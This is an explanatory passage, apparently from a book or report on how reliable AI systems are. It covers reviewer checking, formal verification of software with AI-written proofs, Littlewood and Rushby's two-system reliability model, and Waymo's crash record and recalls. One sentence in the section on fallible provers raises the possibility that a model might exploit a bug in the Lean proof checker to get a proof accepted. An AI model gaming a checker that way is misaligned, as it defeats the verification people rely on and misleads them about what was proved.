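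Airport security builds such practice into the job. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and tells the screener straight away whether they caught the fake. A company could do the same with AI output. If 1 in 1,000 outputs contains an error, adding nine faulty ones to every thousand raises the rate the reviewer sees to about 1 in 100. The company can also use the inserted errors to estimate how often the reviewer misses real ones. A reviewer who catches 140 of 200 has a miss rate of about 30%, if the inserted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If they are easier to spot, the estimate will be too low. The company also has to remove every fake before the output goes to a customer.

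Selective referral sends reviewers only the doubtful cases, so errors make up a larger share of what they see. The best evidence comes from a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening by Kristina Lång and colleagues, with more than 105,000 women. In one arm, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is standard. In the other, AI sent the riskiest cases to two radiologists and the rest to one, and also marked suspicious areas. The AI arm found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. In results published in 2026, 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI arm appeared between screenings, compared with 1.76 under standard screening, so the saving in work did not come from missing more cancers. Because the AI both referred cases and marked suspicious areas, the trial can't separate the benefits of the two.

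Every mammogram in the trial still had at least one human reader. Many companies would like to skip review entirely for outputs that seem safe, which is riskier. Suppose a product makes 100 errors in 10,000 outputs, and reviewers miss errors at the same rates as Wolfe's participants missed tools. If they review everything, they miss 30% of the errors, and 30 reach users. If the product instead refers 1,000 outputs to them, containing 80 of the errors, they miss only about 16% of those, or 13, because errors are more common in this group. With the 20 errors that nobody reviews, 33 reach users, which is nearly as good for a tenth of the reading. But if the referred outputs contain only 50 of the errors, 58 reach users, almost twice as many as with full review. The company can tell which case applies only if people also check a random sample of the outputs that the product did not refer.

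## Proof as a way to remove a class of failures

Voters and reviewers check one answer at a time, and any check can miss a failure. In *formal verification*, an engineer states in a mathematical language what a program must do, then proves that the program does it for every input the stated assumptions allow. Running $n$ tests without a failure only puts an upper limit of about $3/n$ on the failure rate. A valid proof rules out a whole class of failures, so it can justify believing that the program is perfect with respect to that class.

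### A tiny example

The programming language Python has a function that lists numbers at regular intervals. From 3 up to, but not including, 20 in steps of 5, it lists 3, 8, 13 and 18. CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, first works out how long the list will be. For a positive step and a start below the end, it computes

$$1 + \left\lfloor \frac{\text{end} - 1 - \text{start}}{\text{step}} \right\rfloor,$$

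where the brackets mean rounding down. Here that gives $1 + \lfloor 16/5 \rfloor = 4$, which is right.

The specification is that the result must equal the number of whole numbers $k \ge 0$ for which $\text{start} + k \times \text{step} < \text{end}$. The proof takes four steps:

1. Since these are all whole numbers, the condition is the same as $\text{start} + k \times \text{step} \le \text{end} - 1$.
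2. Subtracting the start gives $k \times \text{step} \le \text{end} - 1 - \text{start}$.
3. The step is positive, so this holds exactly when $k$ is at most the rounded-down fraction in the formula.
4. The values of $k$ that count therefore run from 0 to that fraction, and there is one more of them than the fraction itself.

The three inputs are 64-bit numbers, so there are about $6 \times 10^{57}$ combinations, too many for any computer to test. The proof covers every combination with a positive step and a start below the end. If a programmer forgot to subtract the 1, the result would be wrong only when the step divides the distance exactly, which for steps of around a million happens about once in a million random tests. Testers could easily miss this error, but nobody could complete the proof, because step 1 of the argument would no longer lead to the formula.

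Computer arithmetic needs a further step because a 64-bit number has a maximum value. The distance between start and end can be too big for the usual signed format. CPython therefore uses the unsigned format, which goes up to $2^{64}-1$, and the result can never exceed that.

In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents translate this function and thousands of others into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Every proof about this function assumes that the step is not zero. The proofs also cover only the Lean versions, and each version was checked against the real Python only by tests on tens of thousands of inputs. By November 2026, the agents had covered about 16% of CPython and produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs can crash Python or corrupt its memory from ordinary code.

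### The scale of verification in 2026

Until recently, hardly anyone could afford such proofs for large programs. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), it took about three person-years to produce CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates source code into machine instructions). The proof for seL4, the small core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years for fewer than 10,000 lines of code. In *Prediction* (2025), Kleppmann expected AI to make verification cheap enough to become common.

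Less than a year later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the company's model Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic did the work with a partner, Theorem. It took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

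The project started from *fuzz tests*, small programs that feed a library huge numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that 239 of them, once compiled, exit normally on every input smaller than 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. The guarantee covers a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor.

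A library that returns a wrong answer without crashing can still satisfy this theorem, unless the fuzz test checks the answer. The theorem also doesn't cover functions that the test never calls, or versions compiled for other processors. In some cases Claude patched the library first, so the proof covers the patched version rather than the one people had been using. The comparison with seL4 therefore makes the new project look somewhat stronger than it is. The seL4 team proved that the code does everything its specification requires, which is much more than not crashing.

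It is still a big change. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, says that the proofs run to about 180 million lines and that Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a memory overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

Other groups have proved stronger properties of single programs. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of the unmodified machine code of Signal's encryption library. One is that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof that covers an entire program running under Linux on x86, the processor type in most desktop computers and servers. Because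 these projects verify machine code, a compiler bug can't invalidate the result.

### A fallible prover and a small checker

Mathematics gives the clearest example of reliable output from an unreliable source. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude, working largely on its own, wrote a version of the proof that a computer could check. The work took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,500 intermediate theorems.

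If one line in a thousand were wrong, a text of that length would contain 13,000 errors, and a single one can invalidate a proof. But Lean's *kernel*, a small program that applies fixed logical rules, checks every step and rejects any that doesn't follow. As Kleppmann puts it, it therefore doesn't matter if the model hallucinates nonsense. Claude has to try again, which takes time and money, but its mistakes don't get into the accepted proof.

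An AI reviewer can't offer the same protection, because it may find a wrong step as plausible as the model that wrote it did. The kernel doesn't judge plausibility, but it can have bugs, and a model that has to get a proof accepted might stumble on one and exploit it. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) reports that people now raise this possibility whenever a new AI-written proof appears, and that a separate tool for validating Lean proofs is becoming standard.

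People still have to check that the theorem is the one they wanted. This is easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line. For Signal, the proof has 6.5 million lines and depends on about 26,000 more that people have to trust. Those lines specify the security properties and model the processor. If they had one fault per thousand lines, a rate Ladkin considered good practice for ordinary code, they would contain about 26 faults. People would find many of these because a true statement could not be proved, but the dangerous faults are the ones that allow a proof of something false.

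The human work has therefore moved from proofs to specifications. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) makes this point about verification in general. In Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, the main human bottleneck was getting the trusted definitions into a form that people could read and audit.

### What a proof leaves out

The specification that a proof relies on may be wrong. Cryspen, a company that makes verified cryptographic software, had invited people to look for bugs that its proofs should have caught. Symbolic Software (2026), a critic in open dispute with the company, reported a wrong rounding constant in the specification of one decoding step. Verification against that specification would accept code that rounds wrongly and reject correct code.

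The verified part also depends on unverified parts around it. In an earlier post, Symbolic Software (2026) described a fault in a low-level layer of the same library that made the library produce wrong outputs. Cryspen said the bug was in that layer and not in the verified code, which is true, but the bug could still corrupt users' data. Replying for Cryspen in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Bhargavan (2026) said the company was rewriting its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely.

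Larger studies suggest that this pattern is typical: proofs remove the failures they cover, and the remaining bugs are elsewhere. Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017) reviewed and tested three verified distributed systems, which run on several computers at once, and found 16 bugs. Most were where verified code met unverified code or the outside world, and none were in the verified protocols. Xuejun Yang and colleagues (2011) tested C compilers with random programs and reported more than 325 bugs. The few they found in CompCert were in parts that the proof did not cover at the time. In about six years of computing time, they found no program that CompCert's newest version translated wrongly, but they did find such programs for every other compiler they tested.

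Announcements often blur the line between what has been proved and what has not. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to verify "all of the core" chips, or software components, of SP1 Hypercube, which produces cryptographic evidence that a program ran correctly. After a bug turned up, Gunton explained in *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (2026) that the work had established strong properties for certain parts of the system. Keles would like people to always name the property they have proved instead of using the phrase "formally verified software".

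Proofs about software usually assume that the hardware works correctly. In August, Proofcraft (2026) completed a proof that seL4 on 64-bit Arm processors prevents applications from learning information without authorisation. The proof assumes that the processor works as its makers describe, and it doesn't cover what an application might infer from how long operations take. Assumptions about hardware can fail, since in some memory chips a program can flip a bit in one row by repeatedly reading the neighbouring rows.

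Some goals have no formal definition. An engineer who wants a car to "drive considerately" might require a two-second gap to the car in front, and could perhaps prove that the software keeps it. But a car can keep that gap and still never let anyone merge. More rules would catch more such cases, but nobody could prove that the list was complete, because considerate driving has no formal definition to check it against. Keles thinks this problem gets worse the closer software is to its users. Correct behaviour has a mathematical definition for a database, but depends partly on taste for a user interface.

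### Proofs about neural networks

Researchers can also verify neural networks directly, if the network is small or the property is modest. Guy Katz and colleagues (2017) studied 45 networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, each with five inputs and 300 artificial neurons. They proved, for example, that within a certain range of distances and speeds, a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Each neuron either passes on its input or blocks it, so a network this size has up to $2^{300}$ combinations of neuron states. Good methods rule out most of these without examining them, but in the worst case the work probably grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

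Proofs about image classifiers usually show that no sufficiently small change to a particular picture changes its label. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter (2019) obtained such guarantees for large classifiers by adding random noise to many copies of a picture and taking the most common label. On a standard set of photographs, 49% got the right label with a guarantee against changes up to a certain total size. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of that size would alter each colour value by about a third of one step on a scale of 0 to 255. The guarantee is statistical, with a 0.1% chance of being wrong for each picture.

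Language models are even harder to verify. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracies for 151 tiny transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, but these models had learned only to pick the largest of a few numbers. Unlike that task, "give a true and helpful answer" has no exact specification, so a faster verifier alone wouldn't make it possible to prove that a chatbot is perfect in this sense.

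Even for a small network, a proof may apply only to an idealised version of it. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard (2020) found inputs that fooled image classifiers even though a verifier had ruled such inputs out. The verifier's analysis was based on exact numbers, but the computer running the network rounded them.

### Pairing a complex system with a simple one

A product that is too complex to verify can still benefit from a proof about a simpler component. At the Sizewell B reactor, the complex primary protection system may fail on up to 1 in 1,000 demands, while the secondary system is simple enough that an assessor might believe it is perfect. Littlewood and Rushby calculated how much this belief can add to confidence in the reliability of the two systems together.

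The reactor is in danger only if both systems fail on the same demand, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails whenever A does. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect}) = p_A \times p_B,$$

where $p_A$ is A's probability of failure on demand and $p_B$ is the probability that B is imperfect. With $p_A$ at 1 in 1,000 and $p_B$ at 1 in 100, the system fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands.

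Whether B has a fault doesn't depend on the demand, so a demand that makes A fail doesn't make B any more likely to have one. Multiplying two failure rates would not be valid here, because some demands are hard for both systems. If B were an ordinary system that failed on 1 in 100 demands, those could include every demand on which A fails. The pair would then fail on 1 in 1,000 demands, the same rate as A alone.

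The result also differs from an ordinary failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Over a million demands, a system with that rate would fail about ten times, whereas this pair has at most a 1% chance of failing at all.

Both systems could still share a mistake, such as a misunderstanding of what counts as an emergency. Littlewood and Rushby add a probability $C$ for this and assume that the pair then always fails:

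$$P(\text{both fail}) \le C + (1-C) \times p_A \times p_B.$$

They suggest 1 in 100,000 for $C$, which gives a total of about 2 in 100,000. This is an illustration, not the official assessment of Sizewell B. If better engineering lowered both $p_A$ and $p_B$ to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just above 1 in 100,000 because of $C$.

### Putting a number on belief in perfection

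Nobody knows $p_A$ and $p_B$ exactly, and an assessor's estimates of them may be linked. For example, an assessor may think it equally likely that the developers understood the job well or badly. If they understood it well, $p_A$ is 0.0001 and $p_B$ is 0.001. If they understood it badly, $p_A$ is 0.0019 and $p_B$ is 0.019. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, which multiply to 0.00001, but the average of the products is about 0.000018, nearly twice as high. Littlewood and Rushby use $C$ to cover this kind of dependence, which is one reason they don't make $C$ smaller.

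They also cite a method by Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo, "multiply the claims and add the doubts", which needs no assumption about dependence. An assessor who is 95% sure that $p_A$ is below 1 in 10,000, and 90% sure that $p_B$ is too, can be 85% sure that the pair fails on fewer than 1 in 100 million demands.

Estimating $p_B$ is the harder problem. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible for simple, thoroughly verified software. They admit that nobody had experience estimating such probabilities, so their example uses the most cautious of these values. A machine-checked proof is strong evidence, but the assessor still has to allow for the chance that the specification or one of the proof's assumptions is wrong.

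Testing adds little, because B would also pass nearly every test if its fault were extremely rare. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, therefore replace perfection with *quasi-perfection*, a failure probability below some tiny value $\varepsilon$. If $p_B$ is now the probability that B isn't quasi-perfect, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le \varepsilon(1-p_B) + p_A \times p_B.$$

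A reactor might have 100 demands in 50 years, so if B failed on 1 demand in 10,000, it would have a 99% chance of never failing in that time. Testers could rule out a higher failure rate, with 99% confidence, by running about 46,000 simulated demands without a failure. But with $\varepsilon$ at 1 in 10,000 and the other values unchanged, the limit for the pair rises to about 11 in 100,000. To bring that limit close to the original 1 in 100,000, $\varepsilon$ would have to be about 1 in a million, which would require about 4.6 million simulated demands without a failure.

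For an AI product, A could be a chatbot that handles payments, and B the few lines of ordinary code that block any payment the user has not confirmed. Even if an attacker finds a request that always fools the chatbot, so that $p_A$ is 1, the chance that an unconfirmed payment gets through is at most $p_B$. But the method needs a B that is much simpler than A, and a safe action for B to take. A program that could reliably tell whether a chatbot's medical advice was true would have to be about as complex as the chatbot, so an assessor couldn't plausibly call it perfect.

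### False alarms

A second system that can trigger a shutdown can also trigger one when nothing is wrong. Real emergencies are rare, but a protection system has to check for them constantly. A system that checks a reactor once a second makes about 32 million checks a year. With one false alarm per million checks, it would shut the reactor down unnecessarily about 32 times a year, compared with perhaps two times when a shutdown was needed.

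This mostly costs money at a power station, but it can be dangerous in an aircraft. Littlewood and Rushby describe American Airlines Flight 903, which stalled in May 1997. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data, since aircraft don't normally roll that fast. Flight 903 really was rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' instrument displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor did what its designers specified, so a proof of its correctness would not have helped.

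Designers who try to suppress false alarms can also suppress real ones. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate monitor could detect low fuel, but the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel-control computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. Both computers had faults, but the system still counted one as healthy although it could no longer send commands to the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby propose a monitor that checks how the fuel is distributed among the tanks. It could have warned the crew much earlier in the flight, probably with few false alarms.

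## Driverless cars: good averages and recurring rare failures

Safe driving has no complete formal definition, so the operator of a driverless car has to rely mostly on tests and on the record of cars already in use. Waymo, a sister company of Google, has the best-documented record. It runs taxis without human drivers in 15 American cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It publishes its mileage and crash rates and has to report safety defects to the federal regulator, so the public has evidence about both its average performance and its rare failures.

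### Waymo's crash record

Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The table compares their crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer | 85% to 99% fewer |
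| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer | 77% to 85% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer | 79% to 85% fewer |

The comparison includes every crash, whoever caused it. The human figures come from police records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo's analysts leave out freeways and give more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, since busy districts have more crashes. They also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then run into each other, that is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A fleet's crash rate is calculated the second way, so comparing it with the number of human crashes per mile would make the fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is.

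People fail to report many crashes to the police, while Waymo has to report even fairly minor ones. The analysts estimate that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported, so they raise the human figure to account for them. Without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Waymo shows its confidence intervals only as error bars, so the table applies Waymo's method for crash rates (an exact Poisson interval) to the counts and treats the human figures as exact. Three serious crashes are consistent with an expected number anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8, which is 1% to 15% of the human figure. Classification also matters with so few crashes, since counting two more as serious would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%. Waymo calls a crash serious only if a police report confirms it, and marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report.

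The figures for single cities can be weaker still. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta because it had none there. But human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance, and they would have had a 15% chance of having none.

The average human driver is also a fairly low standard, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, in which its cars led to 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars of all ages. Against a tougher benchmark, human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reduction was 90%. Newer safety equipment therefore explains little of the gap.

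The best independent check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. It covers 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes from the companies' crash reports, then judged which of the rest an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. That left 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars, a rate per mile 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same places. The rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, almost the same reduction as Waymo's own figure.

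The results varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was only 35% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, though the Austin sample was small. IIHS also warned that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion of driverless cars. The journalist Andrew Hawkins reports that some safety advocates consider Waymo's data incomplete.

The public data are too limited to compare Waymo's safety with that of a rival such as Tesla. Operators have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo volunteers its mileage. In the IIHS data, Waymo had 89 police-reportable crashes (including those with a human supervisor in the car), Cruise had 50 and Zoox had 10. These counts can't show which company had the safest cars, because a company that drives ten times as far as another can have more crashes and still be much safer.

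### Deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate result for fatal crashes because it hasn't driven far enough for one to be statistically significant. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the 271.3 million miles Waymo had driven by June. Even with no deaths, that distance is just short of the 275 million miles needed to show that driverless cars are no worse than human drivers, and a single death raises the requirement to about 435 million.

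The fleet has almost certainly passed 275 million miles since then. But the national death rate includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's record comes almost entirely from city streets. If human drivers kill fewer people per mile on those streets, Waymo needs more miles to show that it is no worse.

The large fall in serious injuries is a good reason to expect fewer deaths too, particularly as Waymo's cars don't routinely speed and have no driver who could be drunk or distracted. But deaths might not fall, because the remaining crashes could be unusually deadly. For example, a car that drives at speed into a group of road workers could kill several people.

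### Cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's cars repeatedly entered freeway construction zones in 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, describes the spring incidents. In Phoenix, one car on April 11 and five on April 19 drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them.

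On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 cars. (A software recall usually means a formal notice to the regulator and an update, without the cars going back to a factory.) The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo began installing it on June 16 and started to return to freeways on June 25.

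The cars were entering closed lanes again by autumn. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a later federal recall report, 26E-086, which lists at least eight incidents between October 1 and November 6. On November 6, Waymo changed the software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". A few days later, three more cars drove into lanes closed off with cones on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame.

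Those last entries probably happened on November 9. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, takes that date from the recall documents, and it fits KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, which on November 17 placed the entries in the previous week. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) gives the date as November 5, which matters because the entries would then have come before the software change.

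Eight incidents in 37 days is about one every four or five days. If incidents happened at random and freeway mileage stayed the same, Waymo would have needed two weeks without one to show, with 95% confidence, that the change had reduced the rate at all. It went about three days without one. The new entries prove that the change did not remove the problem, but they are too few to show whether the change made entries rarer.

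According to Rivers, another car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on a San Francisco freeway the next day, and briefly drove on the shoulder. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11 and announced the ban on November 17. In a statement that appears in *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), the DMV called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and noted that the incidents came after the corrective actions for May 18.

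To return, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations in their *operating domain*, the conditions in which they are permitted to drive. Waymo also suspended freeway trips in other states. It still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

Waymo filed two recalls on November 19. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on a remedy and knew of no collisions or injuries from this problem. The second concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Waymo filed it after a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating the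 software for this problem on November 6.

Rivers reports that each of the November recalls covered 4,488 cars, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* cites a report that gives 3,871, but that figure is from the June recall, which covered only cars with the fifth-generation system that could use freeways without a driver. The November recalls also cover the sixth generation, so 4,488 is correct.

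### School buses and floodwater

Two earlier recalls concerned different situations. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus, as the law requires, but drove on before the bus had turned off its flashing lights or pulled in its stop arm. Waymo had already updated all the affected cars by the time it filed the report in December 2025.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether that update had failed. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to Claims Journal. The update did not end the problem, but it may have helped. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars had driven about 127 million miles by September 2025. They drove another 144 million in the following nine months. Because the cars drove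 so much more after the update, most violations could have come after it even if they had become somewhat rarer per mile.

Waymo issued the floodwater recall in May 2026 because a car that detected a flooded lane on a faster road might slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* adds that this had happened to a car on a flooded high-speed road, and that the recall covered 3,791 cars. By April 20, Waymo had limited driving in bad weather and updated its maps as a first response, but it was still developing a permanent remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall. Such limits can keep cars away from most floods, but they don't make a car better at handling a flood it does meet.

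| Failure | First fix | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving on while a school bus is still stopped | Software update, late 2025 | Violations continued, and NHTSA opened an inquiry |
| Not stopping for a flooded lane | Weather limits and new maps, April 2026 | A stopgap, with the permanent remedy still to come |
| Entering freeway construction zones | Freeway restrictions and other measures after the April events in Phoenix | Seven entries on May 18, then new software in June and at least eight more incidents from October |
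| Mishandling traffic directions given by hand | Software update, finished November 6, 2026 | Too early to tell |

In nearly all these cases, something temporary overrides the normal rules of the road. For example, cones block a lane that was open the day before, or an officer waves cars through a red light. These situations are rare for any one car, and they vary so much that a fix for one may not work for another. The freeway cases alone involved ramp signs, gaps between cones and a police roadblock. This fits Koopman's heavy-tail argument, though we can't tell from a list of recalls how many more kinds there are.

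### More miles, more failures

The number of failures equals the failure rate times the exposure. Suppose a fleet has 100 failures in 100 million miles. If its developer halves the failure rate while the fleet's mileage grows fourfold, the fleet will have

$$100 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4 = 200$$

failures, twice as many as before.

*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covered 7.14 million miles of Waymo driving up to October 2023. It reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, which comes to three crashes. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 38 times as far, with about 183 injury crashes in total. The rate over the whole period was higher, at 0.67 per million miles, but three crashes are too few to show that the rate rose, since they are compatible with any rate from 0.09 to 1.2.

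More recent figures suggest that Waymo's lead over human drivers has levelled off for injury crashes. Waymo reported 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers at both 170 million and 271 million miles, so its record over the last 100 million miles was probably about as good as before, relative to human driving.

One reason may be that other drivers cause some of the remaining crashes. In the data through June, Waymo's injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% below the figure for human drivers, but its front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% below. These 88 front-to-rear crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes. In some of them, another driver probably ran into the back of a Waymo, and better software may not be able to prevent many crashes of that kind. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, so it's unknown how many of the remaining crashes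 better software couldn't prevent.

The number of driverless car crashes can grow without the roads getting more dangerous. If Waymo's rates hold and its miles replace human driving, its cars prevent about three injury crashes every million miles. But a larger fleet also reveals rare faults, as IBM's many customers did. At the time of the 170-million-mile update, the cars were covering more than four million miles a week. At that pace, a failure that happens once in 100 million miles will happen about twice a year.

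### One program in every car

Failures in a fleet also tend to come in groups, because the cars run much the same software. Suppose a road crew closes a lane in an unusual way and 100 cars pass. If the cars have different human drivers, and each independently has a 1% chance of entering the closed lane by mistake, one driver enters on average, and there is practically no chance that ten do.

Now suppose that all 100 cars run one program, and there is a 1% chance that it misreads closures of this kind. The average is still one car per closure, but there is a 99% chance that no car enters and a 1% chance that all 100 do. The standard deviation of the number of cars that enter is ten times as large as for the human drivers.

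Real cases are less extreme, since cars approach a closure at different angles and in different traffic, and human drivers sometimes follow one another into the same mistake. Still, five cars entered closed areas in Phoenix on one day, seven in the Bay Area on another, and three on Route 101. A clean record is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Confidence intervals like those in the crash table assume that crashes are independent, and millions of miles in ordinary conditions provide little evidence about a situation that would confuse every car at once.

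Shared software makes repairs faster. In June, Waymo updated every car capable of driverless operation within two weeks, which no one could do with millions of human drivers. But a bad update would spread just as fast, and it would reach more cars as the fleet grows. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers a May 2025 recall of 1,212 cars, about a quarter of the number in November 2026.

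### How reliable are human drivers?

In 2022 Alyssa Vance argued in *Humans are very reliable agents* that people underestimate how hard it is to match a human driver. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, one decision in 10 billion leads to a death. That is ten nines of reliability (Vance mistakenly wrote eleven), while a very good neural network at the time might reach four or five on its own task. Vance thought this gap explained why driverless cars had taken so long, and expected AI to reach the human level eventually.

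The number of decisions per mile is a guess, though the death rate is well measured. Human drivers would have nine nines of reliability at ten decisions a mile and eleven at 1,000. Vance called the numbers rough but was confident that any reasonable estimate would leave people far ahead.

Several readers replied with a more serious objection, that most driving mistakes can be corrected. Suppose a driver makes one bad decision in 10,000, or one every 100 miles. At one death per 100 million miles, only one bad decision in a million ends in a death. The driver then has four nines of reliability, about the same as the neural network, and the other six come from what happens after the mistake. The driver notices and brakes, another driver swerves, or the seat belt and crash barrier protect the people in the car. Vance's figure therefore measures the whole traffic system, so comparing it with a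 network's error rate on single images is misleading.

Comparing people and machines on the same kind of outcome avoids this problem. Assuming 100 decisions a mile, Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is one per 150 million decisions, and the human rate of 3.77 is one per 27 million. The assumed number of decisions cancels out when we divide one rate by the other, and Waymo's rate is between five and six times lower. On this measure, at least on city streets, Waymo has passed the level that seemed distant in 2022.

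### Two readings of the same record

Waymo's record is strong evidence that a product built largely on learned software can reach a very low failure rate in an open environment. Its cars had three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58, which counts against the claim that such systems are inherently too unreliable for dangerous work. Part of this record comes from limiting where the cars drive, giving them detailed maps and employing people who can advise a car remotely when the software can't determine how to proceed. A company with only the software could not expect the same results.

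The recalls are equally good evidence that new kinds of failure can appear, and old ones can return after a repair, even when the crash rate is low. In the year to November 2026, regulators and the public learned of problems with how the cars handled school buses, floods, construction zones and police directions. Federal investigators are also looking into a January crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, so other cases may follow.

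These two conclusions are compatible because they rest on different measurements. None of the eleven closed-lane incidents in October and November appears in Waymo's crash comparison, because none involved a crash and the comparison excludes freeways. Driverless cars can crash less and less per mile while repeatedly breaking a rule that protects road workers, and the crash rate will barely change until a car hits a worker. To find out whether such failures are becoming rarer, outsiders would need to know how often cars enter closed lanes or pass stopped school buses, and how often they encounter either.

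## How standards, regulators and developers decide what is reliable enough

When California barred Waymo from its freeways, it asked for evidence that the cars could handle construction zones safely, rather than proof that they would never enter a closed lane again. Safety engineers and regulators usually set requirements this way. They decide whether the *residual risk*, the risk that remains after all planned safeguards are in place, is low enough to accept.

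Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 10,000 as the most that an industrial activity should impose on a member of the public, and a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between the two, a company has to keep reducing the risk until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. If each further cut in the failure rate costs many times as much as the last, the company will reach that point while its product still fails occasionally.

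### Numerical targets

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). Each level is a range of permitted failure rates.

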